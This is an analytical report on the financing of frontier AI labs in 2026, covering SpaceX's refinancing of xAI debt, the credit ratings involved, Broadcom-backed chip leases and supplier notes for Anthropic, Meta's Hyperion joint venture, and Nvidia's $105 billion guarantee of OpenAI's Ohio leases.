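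Shareholders were much keener to fund xAI. It raised $20 billion of new equity in January 2026, more than the combined debt of xAI and X. xAI was not about to run out of money when SpaceX bought it a month later, so calling the merger a rescue would overstate the case.

### SpaceX takes over the debt

The merger in February 2026 valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. On 2 March, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that X and xAI would repay their lenders in full. SpaceX got the money by borrowing $20 billion from five banks through a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding.

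SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion before costs in its June stock-market listing, according to the company's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Three days after the share sale closed, Moody's rated the company Baa1, Fitch BBB+ and S&P BBB. The following week SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in what Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering* calls the largest debut investment-grade bond sale ever. Orders for the bonds peaked at $89 billion, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*.

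The bond terms in this table come from SpaceX (2026). The last two rows are about a later deal, covered below.

| Date | Borrower | Debt | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | xAI | $3 billion of secured notes due 2030 | 12.5% |
| March 2026 | SpaceX | $20 billion bridge loan due 2027 | 4.58% |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | $7 billion of unsecured bonds due 2031 | 5.35% |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | $6 billion due 2033 | 5.65% |
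| June 2026 | SpaceX | $6 billion due 2036 | 5.875% |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | $2.5 billion due 2046 | 6.6% |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | $3.5 billion due 2056 | 6.65% |
| October 2026 | SpaceX | Private debt backed by chips | About 7.75% |
| October 2026 | SpaceX | Lowest-rated private debt | Up to 8.75% |

xAI's notes and SpaceX's 2031 bonds both ran for about five years when sold. The difference between 12.5% and 5.35% is 7.15 percentage points, or about $215 million a year on $3 billion.

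Outlook Business puts the interest on the whole $17.5 billion of old debt at $1.8 billion a year, an average rate of 10.3%. SpaceX's new bonds have an average rate of 5.86%, which would reduce the annual interest on $17.5 billion to about $1.02 billion, a saving of roughly $775 million. SpaceX's total annual interest fell by less than half that amount, to $1.46 billion, because it borrowed more than it had to repay.

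### How much of the saving came from SpaceX

SpaceX's backing explains only part of the 7.15-point difference. SpaceX had just raised $85.7 billion by selling shares, almost five times the old debt, and S&P put its debt at close to zero after adjusting for cash and leases. An independent xAI would also have paid less than 12.5% if it could have raised that much.

The bridge loan doesn't avoid this problem, even though the banks made it three months before the listing. They knew that a listing was coming, and the terms required SpaceX to use some of the proceeds to repay them. All five banks (Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley) also went on to manage the June bond sale, and a bank may lend cheaply for a year or so to win that kind of work. The 5.35% is therefore a better guide than the loan's 4.58% to what investors wanted for holding SpaceX's debt.

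However, xAI's notes were secured and SpaceX's bonds were not, so with the same collateral the gap would have been wider than 7.15 points.

The AI business had also improved. In May 2026 it agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. xAI had built the first of the data centres involved before the merger, so it might have won the contract alone, though a customer planning three years ahead could well have preferred a supplier with SpaceX's finances. Moody's considered the Anthropic deal and a similar one with Google, together worth $75 billion, evidence of the AI division's potential (Mealha, 2026, *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high*).

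The calculation also leaves out a cost to SpaceX. Its bondholders have a claim on the income from Starlink, its satellite internet service, but they are also exposed to the AI business. S&P said that the AI business's uncertain prospects partly offset the strength of SpaceX's other two businesses. If the AI business kept SpaceX from getting a rating in the A range, the long-run average spreads imply about 0.66 percentage points of extra interest, or $165 million a year on $25 billion. Nobody knows what rating SpaceX would have had without xAI, and it would have had much less need to borrow.

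So the merger probably accounts for a large part of the saving, but the data can't give a percentage.

### Where the money for xAI comes from

The usual account is that Starlink pays for xAI. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* described its success as "effectively subsidizing" the AI spending. Starlink is certainly what made SpaceX creditworthy, but in 2025 it had little cash to spare. The prospectus gives each division's adjusted EBITDA, roughly its cash earnings, and its capital spending:

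| Division, 2025 | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, mainly Starlink | $7.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Space | $0.7 billion | $3.8 billion | -$3.2 billion |
| AI, including X | -$1.2 billion | $12.7 billion | -$14.0 billion |

Starlink's surplus was about enough to cover the rocket business, with nothing left for AI. These are combined accounts for a year in which the companies were still separate, so Starlink did not actually pay the other businesses' costs. The companies covered the gap with outside money, including $18.8 billion from share sales and about $9 billion of net borrowing.

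The amounts were larger by the third quarter of 2026. AI revenue was $7.6 billion, mostly from renting out computing capacity, but the AI division accounted for $16.4 billion of SpaceX's $19.6 billion in capital spending (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). The division's capital spending exceeded its revenue by $8.8 billion that quarter, before running costs. The connectivity division's operating profit was $2.4 billion.

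SpaceX helps xAI mainly by giving it access to outside capital on good terms. That access is valuable, but it depends on investors continuing to view SpaceX favorably.

### What the ratings depend on

Moody's rated SpaceX, which now owns xAI, largely as an internet provider. It used its method for telecommunications companies because Starlink brings in most of SpaceX's revenue and earnings, capefearadvisors explained in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Moody's also cited SpaceX's strategic importance to the US government as the main launch provider for NASA and the Defense Department, Cloonan reported in *SpaceX’s strength in space, connectivity supports initial credit ratings, firms say*.

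All three agencies expected SpaceX to burn cash for years. They accepted this partly because they saw the AI buildout as optional. Fitch expected the company to postpone discretionary spending if it had trouble raising money. SpaceX similarly says in its prospectus that it could cut spending on data centres if it needed fewer of them.

Some investors thought the agencies had been generous. A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) noted that when Moody's first rated Nvidia Baa1, the company had more than $1 billion of free cash flow and had been public for 16 years. SpaceX got the same rating within a week of listing, with negative free cash flow. Sal Naro of Coherence Credit Strategies said the agencies were giving SpaceX a lot of credit for things that hadn't happened yet. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson Investors countered, in effect, that much of the spending would pay off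 quickly and that SpaceX could earn upgrades if Musk achieved three-quarters of his plans.

Both can be right, but about different years. SpaceX had so much cash in June that default soon afterwards was very unlikely. The risk is harder to judge for 2028, when S&P expects its borrowings to reach $132 billion. SpaceX's management aims to keep debt at two to three times EBITDA, according to Asianet Newsable's report on Fitch's rating. With $132 billion of debt, that would require EBITDA of $44 billion to $66 billion, or seven to ten times the 2025 figure of $6.6 billion. This is only a rough check, because S&P and Fitch may adjust debt differently. The third quarter's 161% revenue growth makes such an increase more plausible than it seemed in June, but much of the growth has to come from AI, the division the agencies trusted least.

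Moody's was also concerned that Musk's concentrated voting power limits independent oversight by the board, and that the company relies heavily on him. Even if the AI spending is optional, Musk, who founded xAI, would have to agree to slow it.

### What lenders wanted by October

SpaceX's borrowing costs soon rose. On 22 October, *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported that Apollo and Goldman Sachs were leading a $40 billion financing. People familiar with the deal expected about 8.3% on the lowest-rated part and 7.75% on a safer part backed by some of SpaceX's chips. Four days later, *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt* (Hoffman, 2026) put the most expensive part at up to 8.75%, compared with 6.65% for the most expensive bond in June.

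Hoffman attributes the gap of roughly two points to worries about AI. Those worries probably explain much of it, but the June bonds were ordinary investment-grade debt, while the 8.75% rate was for the lowest-rated piece of a private deal. Musk also said most of the new debt is callable, meaning SpaceX can repay it early, and lenders usually charge for that right.

The chip-backed part was set to cost more than any of SpaceX's unsecured bonds from June, even though it had collateral. On 20 October the average yield was 5.9% on US investment-grade bonds and 8.2% on junk bonds, so 7.75% was much closer to junk. If the whole $40 billion cost 7.75%, SpaceX would pay $3.1 billion a year in interest, about twice the interest on its June bonds. This suggests that SpaceX's rating and Starlink's income were no longer enough to get the AI business investment-grade rates, at least for a deal this big.

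According to MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026), Musk credited the $40 billion deal to SpaceX's investment-grade rating and its revenue from rockets and Starlink. He said debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk had an interest in saying so, since many of those companies compete with SpaceX to rent out chips. Anthropic, which has no such revenue, was also lining up $63 billion for chips that month, but it had help from a large supplier. The two deals are therefore consistent with a weaker version of Musk's claim, that an AI borrower needed something beyond its AI business, such as other revenue or a supplier's help, to reassure lenders.

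### Who bears the losses now

Before the merger, xAI's shareholders and lenders stood to lose money if it failed. The lenders charged up to 12.5% interest for that risk and were repaid in full. Now SpaceX's shareholders take the first losses, and its bondholders could also lose money if those losses are large enough. The old xAI's shareholders, including the Saudi company Humain, became part-owners of SpaceX, which also has its rocket and satellite businesses to fall back on.

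SpaceX's shareholders also own the gains, which may be large. AI has overtaken Starlink in revenue, and Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, lists computing leases, Grok and SpaceX's purchase of the coding company Cursor among the reasons. Morningstar was much less confident before the listing. In *When Unicorns Fly* (2026), it said the AI business posed "a material threat of value destruction" and valued SpaceX at $780 billion, about half the $1.5 trillion market value given in the report.

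The Anthropic contract passes some of the risk back to SpaceX's customers, but less than the headline amount suggests. Three years at $1.25 billion a month comes to about $45 billion. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so at any moment SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion. If Anthropic paid the full fee throughout the third quarter, it provided about half of the AI division's revenue. A funding problem at Anthropic would therefore hurt the company that xAI relies on for capital. (The short notice has an advantage for xAI too, because SpaceX could take the chips back to train its own models.)

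Cheaper debt also changes which projects look worthwhile. A project that returns 9% loses money if it is funded with debt at 12.5%, but makes money at 5.35%. Investing in such projects may be sensible if the group's real cost of capital is lower, or the group's other investors may be subsidizing them. The numbers are consistent with either explanation. The AI division invested more in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, but it had paying tenants for much of the capacity.

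SpaceX does have some limits on its spending:

- It has committed to keep at least $25 billion in cash. capefearadvisors pointed out that SpaceX can't use this money for the buildout without putting its rating at risk.
- Management's target of two to three times EBITDA limits borrowing, but management can change its own target.
- It has no plans for dividends or share buybacks, which leaves more cash for lenders and for chips.
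- The bridge loan had a contractual leverage limit. That limit ended when SpaceX repaid the loan with the June bonds, although its bank credit line has conditions of its own.

The first two promises work mainly through SpaceX's credit rating. If SpaceX broke either one, the agencies could downgrade it and its next loan would cost more. That threat is weaker when lenders already charge 7.75% or more, and it won't deter Musk if he thinks the AI race is worth a downgrade. The October deal also shows that the company had not chosen to slow down. Reports differ on its planned capital spending. Sriram wrote that SpaceX expected it to stay near the third-quarter level, while Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* reported guidance of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter alone.

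It is much harder to tell whether the merger changed xAI's approach to safety. Regulators were already scrutinising xAI in early February because Grok had spread sexualised images, so SpaceX's ownership can't explain that failure. SpaceX's income statement puts all research and development on one line ($8.6 billion in 2025), so outsiders can't see whether safety work grew or shrank. The rating agencies did not include how xAI tests its models among the main constraints they named, which were Musk's control, the new rockets and satellites, and the size of the AI buildout.

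In theory, SpaceX has more to lose from a scandal than xAI did alone, because it depends on government contracts and on regulators' permission to use radio frequencies. This could make it more careful with Grok. But Musk controlled both companies before the merger and controls the combined one now, so the merger brought in no new owner to impose different standards.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

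Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have parents that were highly profitable long before they started building frontier models. Neither lab sells its own bonds, so lenders judge the parent's credit, and nobody can observe what the lab would pay to borrow alone. In late 2025 S&P rated Google's owner, Alphabet, AA+ and Meta AA-, which puts even Meta five notches above SpaceX's BBB.

Borrowing is clearly more expensive for SpaceX than for Meta, but the difference is smaller than the one between xAI and SpaceX. In June 2026, SpaceX's bankers offered its 30-year bonds at about two percentage points over Treasuries. Meta had paid 0.98 points over Treasuries for the same maturity the previous October. The extra point or so would cost SpaceX about $10 million a year per billion borrowed, though orders for its bonds were strong enough that the final gap may have been narrower.

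A bigger advantage is how much these parent companies can borrow. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each raised tens of billions of dollars in the bond market within a few months. The Information estimated from S&P's method that each could borrow close to $200 billion more without losing its credit rating, eight times the size of SpaceX's June bond sale. An AI lab in one of these groups could have several bad years before lenders had much reason to worry.

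But their parent companies no longer pay for everything out of profits. KBRA put capital spending by seven big AI infrastructure companies at $574 billion through June 2026, compared with about $243 billion at the end of 2024. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta accounted for about 89% of it. S&P forecasts negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for Alphabet and Meta as well as SpaceX. According to Channelwise, S&P's models generally assume that AI revenue will accelerate in 2028 while spending growth slows. If that doesn't happen, Alphabet and Meta would still have their advertising businesses, but they would have to borrow more or give their labs less.

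Meta has also kept some of its construction debt off its balance sheet. In October 2025 it set up a joint venture for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana expected to cost about $27 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The venture borrows the money, builds the campus and rents it to Meta.

Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. Lenders would normally hesitate to finance such an expensive site for a tenant that could leave so soon. Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12 billion when Meta left, Meta could owe $8 billion.

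Investors charged about 2.25 percentage points over Treasuries for the Hyperion debt, more than twice the spread on Meta's own 30-year bond from the same month. The two differ in maturity and structure, but much of the gap is probably due to the Hyperion lenders' narrower claim. They rely on the rent, the campus and a guarantee that pays out only under certain conditions, whereas Meta's bondholders have a claim on the whole company.

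In return for the higher rate, Meta gets flexibility and keeps most of the debt off its balance sheet, but it does not get rid of the risk. Meta would be most likely to leave Hyperion, the huge AI data centre in Louisiana, if demand for AI computing collapsed, and the site would then be hard to sell for close to what it cost.

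## Anthropic and the chip leases that Broadcom guarantees

Anthropic has no parent company that can borrow for it. It rents many of its chips from companies that exist only to buy them with borrowed money, and the chip company Broadcom protects most of the lenders. Two such deals in 2026, Big Sky and North Star, totaled $98 billion. Each has one part that Broadcom backs and another that depends on Anthropic alone, so they are the best available evidence of what lenders charge Anthropic with and without Broadcom's backing.

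### How the leases work

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops with Broadcom and which compete with Nvidia's processors. In June Broadcom (2026) announced a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Its first deal, Big Sky, provided $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of computing capacity. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

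Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, pieced the deal together from press reports and the filings of the companies around Anthropic:

1. Apollo sponsors a special-purpose vehicle with about $800 million of equity, which takes the first losses.
2. The vehicle borrows about $35 billion and buys the chips.
3. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its rent repays the lenders.
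4. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom owes the senior lenders money up to a limit. It can reduce the bill by taking over the lease or selling the chips.

The debt belongs to the vehicle, and it goes on Anthropic's balance sheet only if accounting rules treat Anthropic as controlling the vehicle. Separately, Anthropic records a liability for its rent once the lease begins. Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion. That exposure grows as the chips go into service and shrinks as Anthropic pays.

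Some companies have more than one role. Google supplies the chips and owned about 14% of Anthropic in mid-2026. Apollo holds the vehicle's riskiest piece, and Apollo's insurance affiliate, Athene, bought some of the safest.

### What Broadcom covers

The terms of Broadcom's residual value guarantee are clearest for North Star, the $63 billion deal announced on 26 October. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between the chips' sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The financing vehicle has about $60 billion of debt, and 72.5% of that is $43.5 billion, slightly more than the $42 billion of senior debt. The guarantee therefore protects the senior lenders almost fully and gives the junior lenders almost no protection.

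If Anthropic defaulted with all $60 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion. The senior lenders would get their money back, and the junior lenders would lose nearly everything. If the chips sold for $50 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the junior lenders would recover $8 billion of their $18 billion.

Andrew Giudici of KBRA noted that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. This makes the guarantee more valuable to lenders and riskier for Broadcom. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson thinks Broadcom has to offer it anyway, since Nvidia supports financing for some of its big customers.

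### What the two deals cost

| | Big Sky | North Star |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Total size | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Capacity | More than 1 gigawatt | About 1.5 gigawatts |
| Senior debt | About $30 billion, mostly at 5.75% | About $42 billion |
| Junior debt | About $4.5 billion at 8.5% | $18 billion with a 10% coupon |
| Junior share of the debt | 13% | 30% |
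| Broadcom's maximum exposure | $29 billion | About $43 billion |

Reports differ slightly on the deals' sizes. InforCapital splits Big Sky into $6 billion of senior notes at one percentage point over Treasuries, $24 billion of senior notes at 5.75% and $4.5 billion of junior notes. The notes total $34.5 billion, or about $35.3 billion with the equity. Other reports put the junior notes at $4.4 billion or $4.6 billion. North Star's two types of debt add up to $60 billion, $3 billion less than the announced total. Some of the difference may be equity, and some may be senior debt, which CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO* puts at "more than" $42 billion.

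Big Sky's junior rate is 2.75 points above 5.75%, a gap that comes to $825 million a year on $30 billion of senior debt. The earlier estimate of $840 million assumed $30.6 billion. If Anthropic could have borrowed the money alone, Broadcom saved it at most $825 million a year in interest, because junior lenders also charge for being repaid last.

Another comparison gives a lower figure. Companies with credit ratings like Anthropic's typically pay about 7% in the public bond market, according to Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal*. At 7% instead of 5.75%, Big Sky's $30 billion of senior debt would have cost an extra $375 million a year. This estimate applies an October yield to a June deal and assumes investors would have bought $30 billion of Anthropic's own debt at a normal price, which is doubtful.

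By October investors wanted a higher return. Blackstone's funds agreed to buy $9 billion of North Star's junior debt, and discounts and fees lift their return above the 10% coupon. On the full $18 billion, the coupon costs $1.8 billion a year, $540 million more than at 7%. Junk spreads had risen since the summer, which explains part of the increase from 8.5%. But North Star's junior debt is in one respect safer than Big Sky's, because it makes up a larger share of the project's total debt. If each project's lenders as a whole recovered 80% of what they were owed without help from Broadcom, Big Sky's junior lenders would get nothing and North Star's would get a third of their money back. So the rise in the rate may understate how much warier lenders had become.

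Even the part that Broadcom backed was hard to arrange. The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* described a plan for about $30 billion of junior debt and $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt, so the final deal was at least a third smaller. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), banks hesitated for almost two months, until Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, accepted higher interest rates and clarified the guarantees.

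The banks plan to sell about $22 billion of the debt as investment-grade bonds, but only after the chips arrive in 2027. They have also agreed to cap the interest rate the vehicle pays. If market rates rise a percentage point above that cap, a five-year bond would sell for about 4% below face value, and the banks would lose roughly $900 million on $22 billion. Banks that keep the loans instead will have less room to fund the next deal.

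The platform aims to finance over 20 gigawatts by 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the prices of the first two deals, that would cost $700 billion to $840 billion. If Broadcom covered the same share in every deal, it would take on well over $500 billion of exposure, though some would expire as the labs paid their rent. Broadcom projects $230 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2028, so lenders would probably start to question its credit long before its exposure reached $500 billion.

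### What the credit ratings rest on

When KBRA rated Anthropic BB+ with a positive outlook in June, it had only limited accounts: revenue, adjusted operating income and Anthropic's own forecasts. It couldn't build a full financial model, so it used a risk-scoring system, CoinGape reported. KBRA also lacked details of a $42 billion borrowing arrangement with Broadcom that took effect in March.

Some lenders considering Big Sky's junior notes also said they had not seen detailed figures, which are standard in such deals, and several declined to lend, according to the news site Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. Part of the 8.5% rate may therefore have compensated lenders for missing information.

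Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing solved much of that problem in October, but it did not produce a better rating. KBRA gave North Star's junior debt the same BB+, and Morningstar DBRS, another rating agency, gave it BB, one notch lower. Blackstone, which has $9 billion of its clients' money in that debt, based its forecast of a double-B rating on advice from leading agencies.

Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not published a rating by late November. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* still described the double-B rating as what bond managers expected. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management told The Business Times that Anthropic's current debts would support an investment-grade rating. He thought the rating would depend on the company's future commitments, short history and circular relationships with suppliers.

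The interest rate on Anthropic's $15 billion bank credit line depends on the company's credit ratings from those three agencies, which do not include KBRA. The banks also hold guarantees and collateral, which they must release once two of the three rate Anthropic investment grade.

### Loans from suppliers

Anthropic can still issue $77 billion of convertible notes to its suppliers, of which $42 billion would go to Broadcom. This is separate from North Star's senior debt, which is also $42 billion. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Anthropic can never draw this money as cash and can only give Broadcom notes instead of paying chip rent.

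The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter instead of collecting. A $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion over five years. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, new notes carry 13% interest, and a $1 billion note would grow to $1.90 billion over five years. Broadcom could then convert notes into shares at 85% of the market price. If it converted $42 billion, it would get shares worth about $49.4 billion.

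The extra $7.4 billion is under 1% of Anthropic's market value in late November, but Anthropic would probably be worth much less if it had missed its revenue targets. The notes help Anthropic through a cash shortage, but they cost more when its business is weak.

Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon's credit facility becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after the listing, according to Amazon's quarterly report, which Cape Fear Advisors cites in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets and capacity milestones in the public contracts, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

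### Bills that don't depend on sales

An earlier, confidential version of the filing gave the clearest breakdown of what Anthropic owes its main suppliers. These figures come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*:

| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related leases | $161.2 billion | Not given | Only after a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall |
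| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | Must pay any shortfall |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Up to $84.5 billion | 2029 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not given | Not given |

The total is about $518 billion. Anthropic must pay roughly 80% of it whether or not it uses the computing.

By November, the filing listed $895.4 billion in commitments of every kind through 2045. This total covers more than the table does, so the $377 billion difference between them doesn't measure what Anthropic added in five weeks. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or terminable, which leaves $681.6 billion in firmer commitments. Nearly all of the conditional part falls due after September 2027.

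Those conditions help Anthropic if demand is lower than expected, but they can leave it short of chips. For example, $34.9 billion of its deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a site. In October Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell a bond of only about $300 million for a Lambda data centre in Kansas City, even at a much higher yield.

Anthropic has commitments of $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors projected its revenue for the same four quarters under two scenarios. If growth keeps slowing, revenue would be $81.7 billion, and the commitments would equal 85% of it. If revenue keeps growing at 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would be $193.6 billion, and the commitments would equal 36% of it. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, before the listing, so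 it could survive one slow year, though surviving several would be much harder.

The bills rise after the first year. Hindustan Times (2026) reported a total of $447.5 billion through 2030, and subtracting the first year leaves an average of about $116 billion a year. In the third quarter, computing cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, paying $116 billion a year would require about $200 billion of annual revenue, three times Anthropic's current pace. This estimate is rough because some of the commitments may lapse and Anthropic will surely sign others.

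At the third quarter's growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would pass $200 billion a year within three quarters. Its computing costs have also fallen sharply relative to revenue since 2025, when it spent $7.33 billion on computing and took in about $4.6 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). But in the third quarter, revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the quarter before, for the first time on record. Computing costs rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue to 58, partly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

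That purchase makes it harder to argue that Anthropic simply overcommitted. A lab that signs too few long contracts may have to rent at higher prices when customers arrive. If the supply of computing will be the main limit on AI, as Anthropic argues, large fixed commitments are reasonable. But they also make it expensive to slow down, because if Anthropic held back a model for six months, it would lose the sales and still owe nearly the same rent.

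Turning away customers also costs Anthropic more when it has already committed to pay for the chips that serve them. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who violated its usage policy.

### Who can vote

Shareholders might be expected to push for growth to cover these bills. Anthropic's voting structure gives them little power to do so. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

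| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

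The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic set up the trust to balance profit against its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law also requires it to weigh that purpose alongside its shareholders' returns.

This strongly protects against an ordinary shareholder revolt. Even if every public investor wanted faster growth, the founders would outvote them, and the Trust would still choose most of the directors. Strategic partners' Class N shares carry no votes and generally become voting shares only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Amazon has also capped its stake at 12%.

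The Trust's power is less secure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi points out that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them, and considers it a good governance body but not really an AI safety body. If so, resistance to investor pressure depends mostly on what the founders want. Lenders may also have doubts about this arrangement, since Moody's counted Musk's concentrated voting power against SpaceX.

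The structure also protects Anthropic from investors who want more caution. Before the listing, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause it until the company had addressed concerns about AI safety and governance. Levine oversees public pension funds with more than $325 billion, some of it in index funds that he expected to buy Anthropic's shares automatically. Anthropic talked to him but still listed in November.

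### Leverage without votes

Lenders and suppliers can influence Anthropic through contracts, without having votes. If Anthropic misses a revenue condition, Broadcom's notes become more expensive, even if every director supported the decision that caused the miss. Certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due immediately and limit Anthropic's ability to use the $42 billion of notes to pay them, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

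Suppliers can also influence which chips Anthropic uses and what it pays for them. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Broadcom being both a supplier and a financing partner creates potential conflicts of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, supply it, distribute Claude and compete with it, and Anthropic warned that their incentives may not fully match its own. Anthropic can borrow more from Amazon's credit facility as Amazon delivers more of its own chips, which gives Anthropic a financial reason to choose Amazon's hardware over a rival's.

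None of the known terms lets a supplier order Anthropic to release a model or cut its safety work. The terms influence Anthropic by making lower revenue costly. Anthropic still announced in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but six weeks is short compared with a five-year lease, and Anthropic had just raised $107 billion.

Anthropic has some leverage too. Reuters expected it to become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. Broadcom's exposure to Anthropic could reach $114 billion, with $72 billion from the two guarantees and $42 billion in notes. That is about as much as Broadcom's projected AI chip revenue for fiscal 2027, although the amounts may overlap and wouldn't all peak at once. If Anthropic had trouble paying, Broadcom would have good reason to renegotiate before enforcing a default that would leave it with many used TPUs. It would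 have much less reason to accept a long voluntary slowdown if Anthropic could still pay.

Anthropic told investors that money from the listing could widen its choice of equipment and funding, and it has started buying some hardware directly. The $107 billion it raised is less than one-sixth of its $681.6 billion of firmer commitments. It needs revenue or new lenders to cover the rest, and either way it will have to convince others that its sales will keep growing.

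## OpenAI and the investors who are also its suppliers

OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026 and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. But it had promised to buy about $665 billion of goods and services, mostly computing, according to Dina's *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (2026). Its suppliers and landlords do most of the borrowing, and several of them also own shares in OpenAI. OpenAI therefore has no bond yield to show what lenders think of it, and the best evidence is its partners' borrowing costs and the guarantees those partners need. The largest known guarantee comes from the chipmaker Nvidia.

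### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building a huge data-centre campus around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI will rent the campus for 20 years. To borrow the money for construction, SB Energy has to convince lenders that OpenAI will pay the rent for the full term, and OpenAI has had no investment-grade credit rating to reassure them.

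In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to stand behind the leases. It disclosed the terms in a Form 8-K, which US companies file to report major events. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes the main passages, and Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee for OpenAI*, summarises the rest:

- Nvidia's total payments can't exceed $105 billion.
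- The guarantee covers leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment and takes effect in stages as the data centres open, starting in 2028.
- Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or otherwise fails to make its payments.
- Nvidia then owes the difference between the lease's guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or a sale.
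- Nvidia can instead take over the lease itself. It can also make SB Energy look for another tenant or start a sale.
- OpenAI must repay Nvidia everything it pays out.
- The guarantee ends 20 years after each lease begins. It ends sooner if OpenAI terminates the lease under its terms or earns a "satisfactory" credit rating.

Press accounts disagreed about what the guarantee covers, as in State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) and Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026). Neither headline is quite right under the terms in the filing. If the tenant misses rent, Nvidia makes up any shortfall between what the site fetches and an agreed minimum, rather than paying the rent month by month. The minimum includes power and transmission costs as well as the value of the buildings, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses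 $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. In its next quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) described its support as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments" and not all of the tenant's obligations.

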